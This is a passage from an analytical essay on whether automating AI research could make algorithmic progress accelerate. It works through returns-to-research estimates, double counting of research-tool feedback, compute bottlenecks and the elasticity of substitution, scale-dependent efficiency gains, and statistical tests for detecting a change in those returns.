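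Greenblatt and Lifland expect duplication to get worse in larger teams, so the workforce grows fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second. This is roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 up to 4,000 people and 0.3 beyond, so each increase in staff speeds up progress about threefold. Speed and quality together then account for only a factor of about six in the 20-fold gain. If nobody ever had to wait, a 50-fold increase in speed would by itself make progress 50 times faster, so most of the extra speed is wasted even under this fairly bullish guess.

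Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might differ. People need time to get started on a project, so a week is worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Companies may also have chosen a balance of staff and compute at which having far fewer staff would hurt progress a lot and having far more would help only a little. Greenblatt doubts that this balance matters much, since AI companies have kept making progress while their compute grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years.

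A commenter on the forum version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that this growth came gradually and gave the field time to adapt. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher but methods designed for far fewer, and it couldn't finish a normal training run in a week. A field that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its routine experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. The commenter argued that the fair comparison is with a company that had adapted in this way, and that nobody has much intuition about how it would perform.

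To defend the symmetry, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have computers similar to ours but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens could run the same thought experiment, with human speed as the speed they would reach by automating research. Unless we have evidence that our position differs from theirs, we should expect a similar gain from the next speedup.

Waiting time may explain why the positions differ. Suppose human researchers spend half of each project thinking and half waiting for experiments of fixed length. The aliens would spend 98% of theirs thinking, so a fiftyfold gain in thinking speed, which would bring them to human speed, would make their projects about 25 times as fast. Another fiftyfold gain would make human projects only twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a factor of seven for each step, because it assumes that faster thinking keeps making up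 for scarce experiments at the same rate, however fast the thinking gets.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether fast researchers can learn what they need from short experiments. In the forum comments, Greenblatt suggested that a lab could aim for a smaller final model, trained with a thousandth of the compute, and run many experiments near that scale. He estimated that this would set the lab back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a sufficiently fast lab could make up. A commenter doubted that small models are always informative and asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2. Another pointed out that many published ideas worked at small scale but didn't help, or even did harm, at a larger one.

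## Whether past returns already include feedback from better research tools

AI researchers have long used the products of their own field, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI has had feedback loops "for a long time". If better software was already speeding up research when humans did it, estimates of returns from those years include some of that effect. Forecasts of automated research usually assume that this feedback begins with automation, but a forecaster who adds it to estimates that already include it will expect too much acceleration.

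### Tools that AI research made for itself

Training a neural network means repeatedly calculating how each of its parameters should change. Researchers once worked out much of this by hand for every new design. Libraries such as TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, and PyTorch, which Facebook released a year later, do it automatically. Other programs search for good training settings, which people used to find by trial and error. Both kinds of tool must have saved a lot of time, but nobody seems to have measured how much they sped up the field.

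Reductions in the compute that experiments need are better measured. Forethought cites OpenAI's estimate that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved every 16 months. That is a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019, so an experiment that took a week in 2012 would have taken less than four hours on the same machine in 2019. Researchers also learned to get more out of small experiments. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Research probably benefited much less than these figures suggest, because labs used most of the saved compute to train larger models.

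Coding assistants arrived in 2021 with GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types. Several AI researchers told Forethought that it had roughly doubled their productivity while programming. But a 2025 study by Becker and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. By then, researchers were also using language models to summarise papers and generate training data. GPT-4 could help design new model architectures, but as of March 2025 Forethought knew of no case where this had advanced the state of the art.

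AI has also found a few improvements directly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, matching one year of progress would take about 110 gains of that size.

The strength of the old feedback is therefore mostly unknown. Fortunately, a forecaster may not need to know it.

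### Why a headcount estimate already counts the tools

Neither Forethought nor Ho and Whitfill include a separate term for researchers' tools when they measure research effort by headcount. The algebra below extends the idea production function to show how such an estimate would be affected if the tools were also improving. This extension is new and does not come from published work.

Let L be the number of human researchers. Suppose that tools have a weight of a in research effort, and that their quality rises in proportion to A^κ:

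R = L^(1−a) · (A^κ)^a

If κ is one, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes research tools twice as good. If *a* is 0.3, these better tools raise research effort by 23%, while doubling the staff raises it by 62%.

1. Putting R into the equation for the growth rate gives g_A = δ · L^(λ(1−a)) · A^(λaκ−β). Better tools offset part of the growing difficulty, so the drag on progress falls from β to β − λaκ.
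2. Under balanced growth, the push from hiring equals the remaining drag: λ(1−a) g_L = (β − λaκ) g_A. Someone who divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of headcount therefore gets λ(1−a)/(β − λaκ).
3. Automation replaces L with AI labour that grows in proportion to A, as in the simulation by Davidson and Houlden. The exponent on A becomes λ(1−a) + λaκ − β.
4. Progress accelerates if this exponent is above zero, which means that λ(1−a) has to exceed β − λaκ. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio in step 2, so progress accelerates exactly when the measured ratio exceeds one.

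(The last step requires β to be larger than λaκ. Otherwise better tools alone would have kept progress from slowing, even with no hiring.)

Past feedback from better research tools made efficiency grow faster for a given rate of hiring, so the headcount ratio already includes it. The forecaster can therefore compare that ratio with one, as in the simple model, without knowing a or κ.

### The error in numbers

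Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.72, a is 0.3 and κ is 1. The exponent on headcount is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Tools reduce the drag by 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, from 0.72 to 0.54. The measured ratio is therefore 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. After automation, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 8%.

If efficiency initially triples each year, a thousandfold improvement would take about ten years. A forecaster might wrongly predict about five, on the grounds that the 0.78 covers only people, who have a weight of 70% in research effort, and that automated research would also have better and better tools. The forecaster would then divide 0.78 by 0.7 to get 1.11, which implies that the growth rate rises by 4% with each doubling.

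Dividing by 0.7 would be correct if tools had started improving only after research was automated. The measured ratio would then have been 0.42/0.72, or 0.58, and dividing it by 0.7 would give the correct value, 0.83. The correction is wrong for years when the tools were already improving.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration avoids the problem if the forecaster counts each path by which efficiency affects its own improvement only once. In the example, the direct path has a strength of 1 − 0.54, or 0.46, which already includes the effect of tools. AI labour adds 0.42, for a total of 0.88, which is below the 1 required for acceleration. Adding another 0.18 for tools would count them twice, raising the total to 1.06 and changing the forecast from slowdown to acceleration.

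The size of the error depends on how quickly the tools improve. The next table changes κ and keeps the other values the same.

| κ | Measured ratio | Change in growth rate per doubling after automation | Ratio if the tools count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | −19% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −14% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.78 | −8% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.17 | +4% | 2.17 |

The measured ratio is on the correct side of one in every row. When κ is one, even the weight of the tools doesn't affect the outcome. Raising a from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the measured ratio to 0.71, but the growth rate still falls by 8% per doubling, because people and tools both end up growing in proportion to A.

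The same mistake is possible with experiments that need less compute. Forethought points out that better algorithms would let AI researchers run more experiments on a fixed stock of chips, but human researchers had this advantage too. If a lab's hardware quadruples in a year and each experiment needs a third of the compute, the lab can run twelve times as many experiments of the same kind. Holding the hardware fixed removes the factor of four but leaves the factor of three, which human researchers also had. Forethought reasonably uses this gain to argue that fixed hardware need not stop progress. Using it to raise r above its historical value would count it twice.

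### Estimates that count tools as effort

The chess estimate measures effort by the number of tests rather than by headcount. If better programming tools help volunteers write more tests, measured effort rises, so the estimated returns include less of the tools' contribution. A forecaster using this kind of estimate therefore has to add the feedback from tools, but only once.

In the example above, a complete measure of effort, including tools, would give an r of 0.83. After automation, a 1% gain in efficiency would add 0.7% to effort through AI labour and 0.3% through tools, for a total of 1%, so the product to compare with one would be 0.83. Leaving out the tools would give 0.58 and greatly overstate the slowdown.

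Counts of published papers fall between these cases. Coding and writing assistants help people produce more papers, so part of the improvement in tools appears as effort and part as higher returns. Nobody knows the proportions, so it is hard to say how much feedback to add to an estimate based on papers.

### Tools from outside the field

AI researchers also benefited from tools whose development depended little on AI, such as general programming languages, code-sharing websites and faster chips. These tools would have improved even if algorithmic efficiency had not. A headcount ratio includes their contribution, but automated research would not necessarily make them improve faster.

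Suppose all the tools in the example came from outside AI and improved twice as fast as headcount grew, in logarithms. The measured ratio would be 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 2)/0.72, or about 1.08, which seems to predict acceleration. But if the tools stopped improving after automation, each doubling of efficiency would lower the growth rate by 19%. If they kept improving at their old pace, they would still contribute to progress, but the acceleration would not be self-sustaining because it would depend on work done outside AI.

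The bias could also go the other way. AI researchers might start improving programming languages or other general tools that AI had never affected. This would create feedback that the human-era ratio does not include, so adding it would not be double counting.

### Whether the trend already includes AI's contribution

In the discussion under one of his forum posts, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that software alone could drive an acceleration at roughly 50%. A commenter was doubtful, arguing that AI had always progressed by scaling hardware, algorithms and spending together, so the historical trend already reflected hardware growing more slowly than software improves. The commenter saw no reason for algorithms to start pulling far ahead of the other inputs, but added that one possible reply was that AI had been helping with AI research for only the past 12 to 18 months.

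Greenblatt answered that the key question is whether doubling research labour more than doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. He tried to estimate this from past growth in efficiency, labour and hardware, giving labour a weight of 0.6. The commenter deep, in *All of deep's Comments + Replies*, found an error in the method and calculated a ratio of 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. Greenblatt accepted the correction, but he had also come to think that doubling algorithmic efficiency might quadruple effective AI labour, which would raise the ratio to 1.8 under the corrected method.

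deep multiplied the returns to all research inputs by 0.6 because the scenario holds compute fixed, so only labour keeps growing. Tools that improve with the software need no such reduction.

A historical trend can contain feedback, as the sceptical commenter said. But human research labour grew through hiring, whereas once AI does the research, better software also adds labour, which is a feedback loop the past lacked. In the numerical example, if hiring stopped and people kept doing the research, each doubling of efficiency would lower the growth rate by 31%, even with better tools. With automation, each doubling would lower it by 8%. A measured ratio above one would mean that automation turned steady progress into accelerating progress, however much tools had already been helping human researchers.

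Participants in another online discussion debated whether a trend line in AI capabilities already included the gains from AI assistants. One knew research engineers who reported working more than three times as fast, and thought such a large effect must already show in the data. This participant argued that programmers' productivity had been growing exponentially for about two years, and that the trend would have been slower without that growth. Several others doubted the factor of three. One of them said that even if coding were three times as fast, overall algorithmic progress might be only about 30% faster, because researchers also do other work and have to wait for experiments.

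The most important reply was that exponential growth can have almost no visible effect at first if it starts from a low level. Suppose AI assistance makes research 1% faster in the first year and this gain doubles every year. By the fourth year the gain is 8%, which would be too small to detect given the uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. By the seventh it is 64%. A trend fitted to the first four years would capture very little of this later speedup. There is some evidence that the gains did start small. Four researchers at frontier companies, surveyed in late 2024, put the speedup for their whole company at only 1.1 to 1.2 times.

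The two sides assume different kinds of feedback. In the derivation above, a 1% gain in efficiency improves tools by κ%, however good the tools already are. That may describe cheaper experiments well. But when an AI system does some of the research itself, its labour adds to human labour, so the strength of the feedback depends on the AI's share of the work. A 1% improvement in AI adds about 0.02% to total research labour if AI supplies 2% of it, and 0.5% if AI supplies half.

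The rule against counting tools twice therefore applies only to feedback as strong as it was in the human era. If κ were one in that era but rose to two as tools became capable of research, a forecaster relying on the measured ratio of 0.78 would predict a slowdown, while the growth rate would rise by 4% per doubling. The forecaster could justify adding the increase in feedback, but not the feedback that already existed.

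### AI labour that headcounts miss

Headcounts have recently become a worse measure of effort because AI systems now do some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but headcounts would not reflect any of this change.

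Cunningham and colleagues leave out spending on AI labour because they have no data on it. They get an r of one by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They defend the omission by noting that AI labour is probably still a small share of spending, and that their efficiency figure dates from 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

Even as a small share of the research budget, AI labour could matter if it grew as fast as OpenAI's compute for internal coding. If the company's total research compute was tripling each year, the 100-fold rise in coding's share means that compute for coding grew about 170-fold in six months. If AI labour averaged 1% of the research budget over those months and efficiency kept improving at its usual rate, including AI labour would lower r from 1 to about 0.92. With an average of 5%, r would be about 0.70.

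Most of that growth came from using more chips, not from feedback through better software. If software tripled each chip's productivity every year, it would have made each chip only about 1.7 times as productive in six months, while the lab used 170 times as much compute. A headcount ratio handles better software correctly, but it attributes the effect of the extra chips to human researchers, which makes the returns look too high. Such growth also can't last, because a share of compute can't exceed 100%.

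Data from before coding agents avoid this problem, since AI did very little of the research then.

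## How much of past progress came from growing compute

The estimates from human researchers cover years when AI companies expanded their computing power at least as fast as their staff. A forecaster who counts only people therefore credits them with progress that the extra chips made possible. This error matters most in forecasts of research on a fixed stock of chips, because computing power no longer grows.

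### Counting compute as an input

Suppose research effort combines labour L and experiment compute E, as in Davidson and Houlden's equation, R = L^α · E^(1−α). The weight on labour is α, and the growth of effort is a weighted average:

g_R = α · g_L + (1 − α) · g_E

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 in natural logarithms. If efficiency triples each year (1.10) and research staff grows at 0.86, the rate Tadepalli used, the correction takes three steps.

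1. Counting only staff, r is 1.10/0.86, or 1.28.
2. With equal weights on staff and chips, effort grows by 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 1.19, or about 1.03 a year. That lowers r to 1.07.
3. After automation on fixed chips, only labour grows with the software, so each doubling of efficiency adds half a doubling of effort. The part of r available to labour alone is 0.5 × 1.07, or about 0.54.

With λ at 0.6, the first figure implies that each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 10%, while the last implies that it lowers the rate by 16%. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would take about four years under the first figure and more than 17 under the last.

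Most of the drop comes from the third step. Adding chips to the count changes r only a little, because chips grew only somewhat faster than staff. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that both tripled each year, in which case adding chips would not change r. But in the example, chips still supplied 58% of the growth in effort. If companies had stopped buying chips and kept hiring at the same rate, efficiency growth would eventually have settled at about 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold.

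The threshold of one applies to the 0.54 figure only if each doubling of efficiency doubles AI labour. If each doubling of efficiency doubled labour twice, as in Davidson and Houlden's middle case, the figure would return to 1.07, just above the threshold.

Cheaper experiments don't provide a similar escape, because the calculation measures compute in chips rather than experiments, so the 0.54 already includes the savings.

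### How the weights change the result

An input's share of the research budget can again serve as its weight. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company's budget shows what it believes each input is worth, even if the company spends its money badly. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

| Weight on labour | r, counting staff and chips | Part available to labour alone |
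|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 33% | 1.02 | 0.34 |

Labour's weight hardly affects r but largely determines what labour can achieve alone. At these growth rates, the weight would have to exceed 83% for labour to clear the threshold without improvements in model quality.

In an exchange under Ryan Greenblatt's forum post, the commenter deep applied the same correction to different numbers. Efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, compute 4-fold and staff only 1.6-fold, and labour had a weight of 60%. Attributing all the efficiency growth to staff would give an r of 2.7. Counting compute as an input too lowers r to 1.5, and multiplying by labour's weight gives deep's ratio of 0.9. The correction is larger here than in the first example because compute grew so much faster than staff.

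Greenblatt originally divided the yearly growth factors, 3.5 for efficiency and about 2.3 for effort, instead of the growth rates. This mistake is easy to repeat because over one year both methods give 1.5. Over two years, the factors are about 12.3 and 5.3, and dividing them gives 2.3, although nothing about the research has changed. Dividing growth rates gives the same answer for any period.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

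In the equation with fixed weights, another 1% of labour always adds the same percentage to research effort, however scarce experiments become. This is optimistic, because a lab with a million AI researchers and one computer cluster might have nothing useful for another million to do.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Tadepalli used it for different research tasks, but here it applies to labour and experiment compute. The more general equation is

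R = [α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is one, this reduces to the earlier equation. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, so more thinking can make up for having few experiments. When it is below one, they are complements, and the scarce input limits total research effort however much the other increases. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and compute does not, if the two inputs start with equal weights.

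| σ | Labour grows 100-fold | Labour grows 10,000-fold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | no ceiling |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 11 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out when progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research and compute stayed fixed. If σ is above one, r must also be above one. If σ is exactly one, r times the weight on labour must exceed one, as in the third step above. If σ is below one, β must be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers could have set off the acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

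Even with a ceiling, progress can speed up a lot temporarily. If σ is 0.8, effort could rise up to 16-fold. With λ at 0.6, that would make progress about five times as fast.

The condition for complements also depends on the assumption that better software does not change the number of experiments the chips can run. Commenters on the forum version of the paper pointed out that doubling efficiency might double both that number and the number of AI researchers. The two inputs would then stay in proportion, and an r above one would be enough whatever the value of σ. But the estimate of r would have to include the experiments added by better software as research effort. In the example with equal weights, this lowers r from 1.07 to 0.70 if the compute needed per experiment has fallen as fast as the compute needed for training.

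The argument also fails if useful experiments have to be about as large as the lab's biggest training run. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms raise the effective size of both by the same proportion, so the number of such experiments stays the same. A lab could run more of these experiments only if it stopped making its largest models more powerful.

### What four companies' spending says about σ

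Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so a company that could easily replace people with chips should have bought far more compute per person.

In the first specification, the inputs to research are labor and raw compute. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with 2.58% more compute per employee, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

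The second specification counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models. As the models grew, each experiment needed more compute, and its price rose faster than wages even though compute became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as one would expect if people could not replace experiments. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

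The same purchasing data therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on the specification. If σ is 2.58, fixed compute would slow automated research but could not cap it, whereas if σ is zero, extra AI researchers would add nothing unless experiments increased too. Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with other samples and measures, and the result from each specification stayed much the same.

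They see one sign against the first specification. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. This evidence would be stronger if the data behind the second specification were better.

A serious weakness of those data is that Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute. They assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine instead of one third.

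A constant error would not affect the estimates of σ, which depend only on changes in the ratio of compute to staff. But if the true ratio of research to training compute changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. In that case, if people and experiments were perfect complements, these companies would have had no use for the staff they kept hiring.

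Both estimates have other problems. A successful lab may raise wages and buy more chips in the same year, and the data can't show whether one caused the other. All four companies were also scaling up quickly, which leaves little independent variation. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even perfect records would cover only human labour. A company could hire more researchers, but none who thought 30 times as fast or far surpassed the best people in the field, so its spending can't show whether greater speed or ability would replace experiments. The estimate of σ also comes from the era of human researchers, so it may not apply to AI either.

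Evidence from other industries has a similar limitation. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing was below one. If AI research resembled manufacturing, compute would eventually limit its progress. Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that these estimates need not apply to AI research.

His reply is reasonable, because a worker without a machine may produce almost nothing, while a researcher short of compute can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully or learn more from the results. Factory data also don't cover cases where labour grows a thousandfold and machines do not. His reply removes a reason to expect a bottleneck, but it gives no reason to think that σ in AI research is above one.

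### Improvements that depend on scale

Researchers use compute to make discoveries, but the amount of compute used in training may also determine how much those discoveries improve efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a training run of 10^15 calculations but raises it a thousandfold in a run of 10^25. If many improvements are like that, measured efficiency can rise simply because companies train larger models.

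Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They then removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

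The gains from separate improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer, but the measured improvement from combining them was only 7.9-fold. After including other improvements reported in the literature, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

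They found most of the missing progress by training both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at the weaker of two performance targets and 29-fold at the stronger. Their fitted curves imply that this advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute. Removing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 barely changed how performance grew with compute, so those improvements were worth about the same at every size tested.

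The other change that depended on scale was in how companies divided compute between larger models and more data. In 2022, researchers found that the usual rule gave too little to data, and that following it wasted more compute the larger the training run.

The first version of the paper accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Two scale-dependent changes contributed 2,700-fold, which multiplies with only about 2.6-fold from everything else. A revision lowered the total to 3,360-fold and the scale-dependent part to about 1,300-fold. Measured in doublings, the scale-dependent part is 88% to 89% of the total in both versions.

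The share of the gain that came from the two changes is more reliable than the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and extended the curves from there. The total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the slopes of the two curves were a quarter smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were a quarter larger. In either case, the two changes account for most of the gain.

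Their experiments also left out better training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap to the 22,000-fold estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from data quality. Some of that progress might continue on fixed compute, since AI systems could help produce and select data. The gap may also be smaller than it appears. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the 22,000-fold estimate could be about ten times too high because models with more compute also tended to use better methods.

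### Why fixed compute might stop the gains

According to Gundlach and colleagues, if companies trained the same Transformer design with more compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year without any new ideas. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would not rise at all. Both comparisons are correct, so no single figure for A describes progress at every scale.

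A forecaster who uses the first comparison would credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Those gains stop as soon as compute stops growing, however many AI researchers the lab has. The lab still couldn't use new methods that need even more compute, and such methods might look worthless in a small experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. With equal weights and the growth of staff and chips used earlier, these rates give an r of 0.40 and 0.89, respectively. The part available to labour alone would be 0.20 and 0.45. The estimates show that r can differ by a factor of two depending on the scale at which a forecaster measures progress. They are not forecasts for a lab with fixed compute, since such a lab would keep the large machines it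 already had.

An extreme case shows how this could end an acceleration. Forecasters usually assume that capability is proportional to A · T, where T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. Cunningham and colleagues consider this alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. The better algorithms help only when the lab gets more compute. If T then doubles to 200, capability immediately rises fourfold. AI researchers could therefore discover excellent methods quickly and still produce little improvement until new data centres opened.

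### What researchers would look for under fixed compute

The pattern Gundlach and colleagues found might also result from how researchers chose their problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people developed methods suited to large training runs because compute was growing. They ask why nobody has already designed a system that would be superintelligent if enough compute existed. One answer is that researchers look for methods that suit the machines they have or expect to have soon, because they have little reason to look for methods they can't yet run and no way to test them.

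People aim their inventions at whatever is plentiful or profitable to use, which economists call directed technical change. A lab that expected its compute to stay fixed would therefore have a reason to look for methods that get more from the same training run. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic labs, which have far less compute than companies, already do this to some extent. Rapid self-improvement might therefore be possible on fixed compute, even though most past gains depended on scale.

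This is closer to the original Lucas critique than most doubts about the estimates are, because the change comes from people responding to new incentives. The historical share of nearly 90% would reflect what researchers wanted while compute was growing, so it would be a poor guide to what they, or AI systems working for them, could find once compute stopped growing.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to this view. Its contributors achieved a 33-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, or roughly sixfold a year, far above the 1.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues give for small scale. The two rates aren't fully comparable, since the contest measures time rather than calculations and so also rewards better use of the chips. Contributors also started from a program with plenty of room for improvement and could borrow ideas from large labs.

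There is also evidence against this: academic researchers have long had a strong reason to make small training runs more efficient, yet the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested added up to less than tenfold at small scale. Perhaps too few people were looking, or most academics wanted methods that large companies would adopt. But changing the incentives would help only if better methods for a fixed amount of compute exist and AI researchers can find them. We can't tell from the record of human research whether that is true, because the leading labs never had to put their full effort into looking for such methods.

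## How a change in the returns could be detected

AI systems do a growing share of the research at AI companies, which now produces data that could not have existed when humans did all of it. It is still hard to detect a change in r by repeatedly estimating it, because r relates research effort to the quality of the resulting models, and most of the new data measure only one or the other. The usual way of estimating r also fails when effort suddenly grows faster, as it would when automation begins.

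### Tests for a structural break

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. Suppose an analyst suspects that a relation changed when coding agents arrived. The analyst fits one line to the whole record, then fits separate lines to the periods before and after, and compares the errors:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. There are n observations, and each line has k coefficients (two, if it has a slope and a constant). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst concludes there was a break only if F is larger than chance would explain.

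The analyst has to choose the date without looking at the data, because noise alone puts bends in a chart and testing wherever the chart bends will find too many breaks. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for unknown dates. It tries every allowed date, keeps the one that fits best and can then search for further breaks. To make up for the searching, it requires a larger estimated change, typically about 2.9 standard errors instead of 2 for a single coefficient in a long series. Each period must also contain a minimum share of the data, often 15%, so the method could not find a break in the last five months of a three-year monthly record.

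Either test would be unlikely to detect a modest change from only a few years of estimates. Suppose a forecaster has five yearly estimates of r from before automation and two from after, each with a typical error of 0.4, and the true value rises from 1.0 to 1.3. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.33, which is larger than the change itself. Even a forecaster who knew exactly when the change happened would detect it only about 15% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Unlimited data from after the change would raise that to only 39%, because the five earlier estimates would still leave the original value of r uncertain.

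An error of 0.4 for a single year is optimistic, because the published range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, implies an error of about 0.65 even for the whole record. Measuring more often helps little when neighbouring values move together. In the American productivity data, for example, 67 years provided about as much information as three unrelated years would.

### A false alarm when effort jumps

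Suppose λ and β are both 0.6, so r is 1, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow at 1.10 a year in logarithms, or threefold. Then a lab starts using AI researchers, and the growth rate of effort jumps to 2.0. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth immediately drops from 1 to 1.10/2.0, or 0.55, although the returns have not changed.

Efficiency takes time to respond. By the earlier equation for the pace of progress, its growth rate initially rises at 0.6 × (2.0 − 1.10), or 54% a year, then rises more slowly as it approaches 2.0.

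| Time since the jump | Growth of efficiency (log, per year) | Ratio counting all effort | Ratio counting only staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 1.38 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| 2 years | 1.86 | 0.93 | 1.69 |
| 3 years | 1.96 | 0.98 | 1.78 |

The last column assumes that staff still grows at 1.10 a year and that the forecaster leaves out AI labour. After one year, two forecasters looking at the same lab could both be wrong, with one reporting that returns had fallen by a fifth and the other that they had risen by almost half.

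A forecaster can correct the ratio by adding the change in the pace of progress:

r = [g_A + (yearly change in ln g_A) / β] / g_R

At the moment of the jump, this gives (1.10 + 0.54/0.6)/2.0 = 1, as it should. But the correction requires β, which can't be estimated from the ratio. Guessing 0.3 for β instead of 0.6 gives 1.45, and guessing 1.2 gives 0.78. The correction also requires the rate at which growth is changing, and researchers can barely measure growth itself.

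### The index that sped up in 2024

Benchmarks are the longest public record of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In September 2026, it put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the faster pace has held steady.

The index measures output, which depends on more than software. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold rise in training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. They cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so if the product rises tenfold in a year, software accounts for a factor of 2 to 2.5. The same conversion fails for the years before April 2024. The pace then, about 8 points a year, would correspond to a 3.4-fold rise, which is less than compute alone should have produced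 and would imply that software was getting worse. Index points are therefore a poor unit for comparing algorithmic efficiency across the 2024 break.

A rise in r could have caused the faster trend, but so could faster growth in effort, the new methods behind reasoning models, or more training aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. AI labour is an unlikely cause, since the trend changed about ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

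Whether 2026 brought a second break is less clear. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asks whether Claude Mythos Preview rose above the post-2024 trend, though Epoch AI had not published an official score for it when he wrote. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. A bigger training run could also explain one unusually good model. He also looks at the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, but growing demand for AI products would raise it too.

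### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures who does the research. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that work at AL4 rose from under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic classified the work from internal records, including Slack messages.

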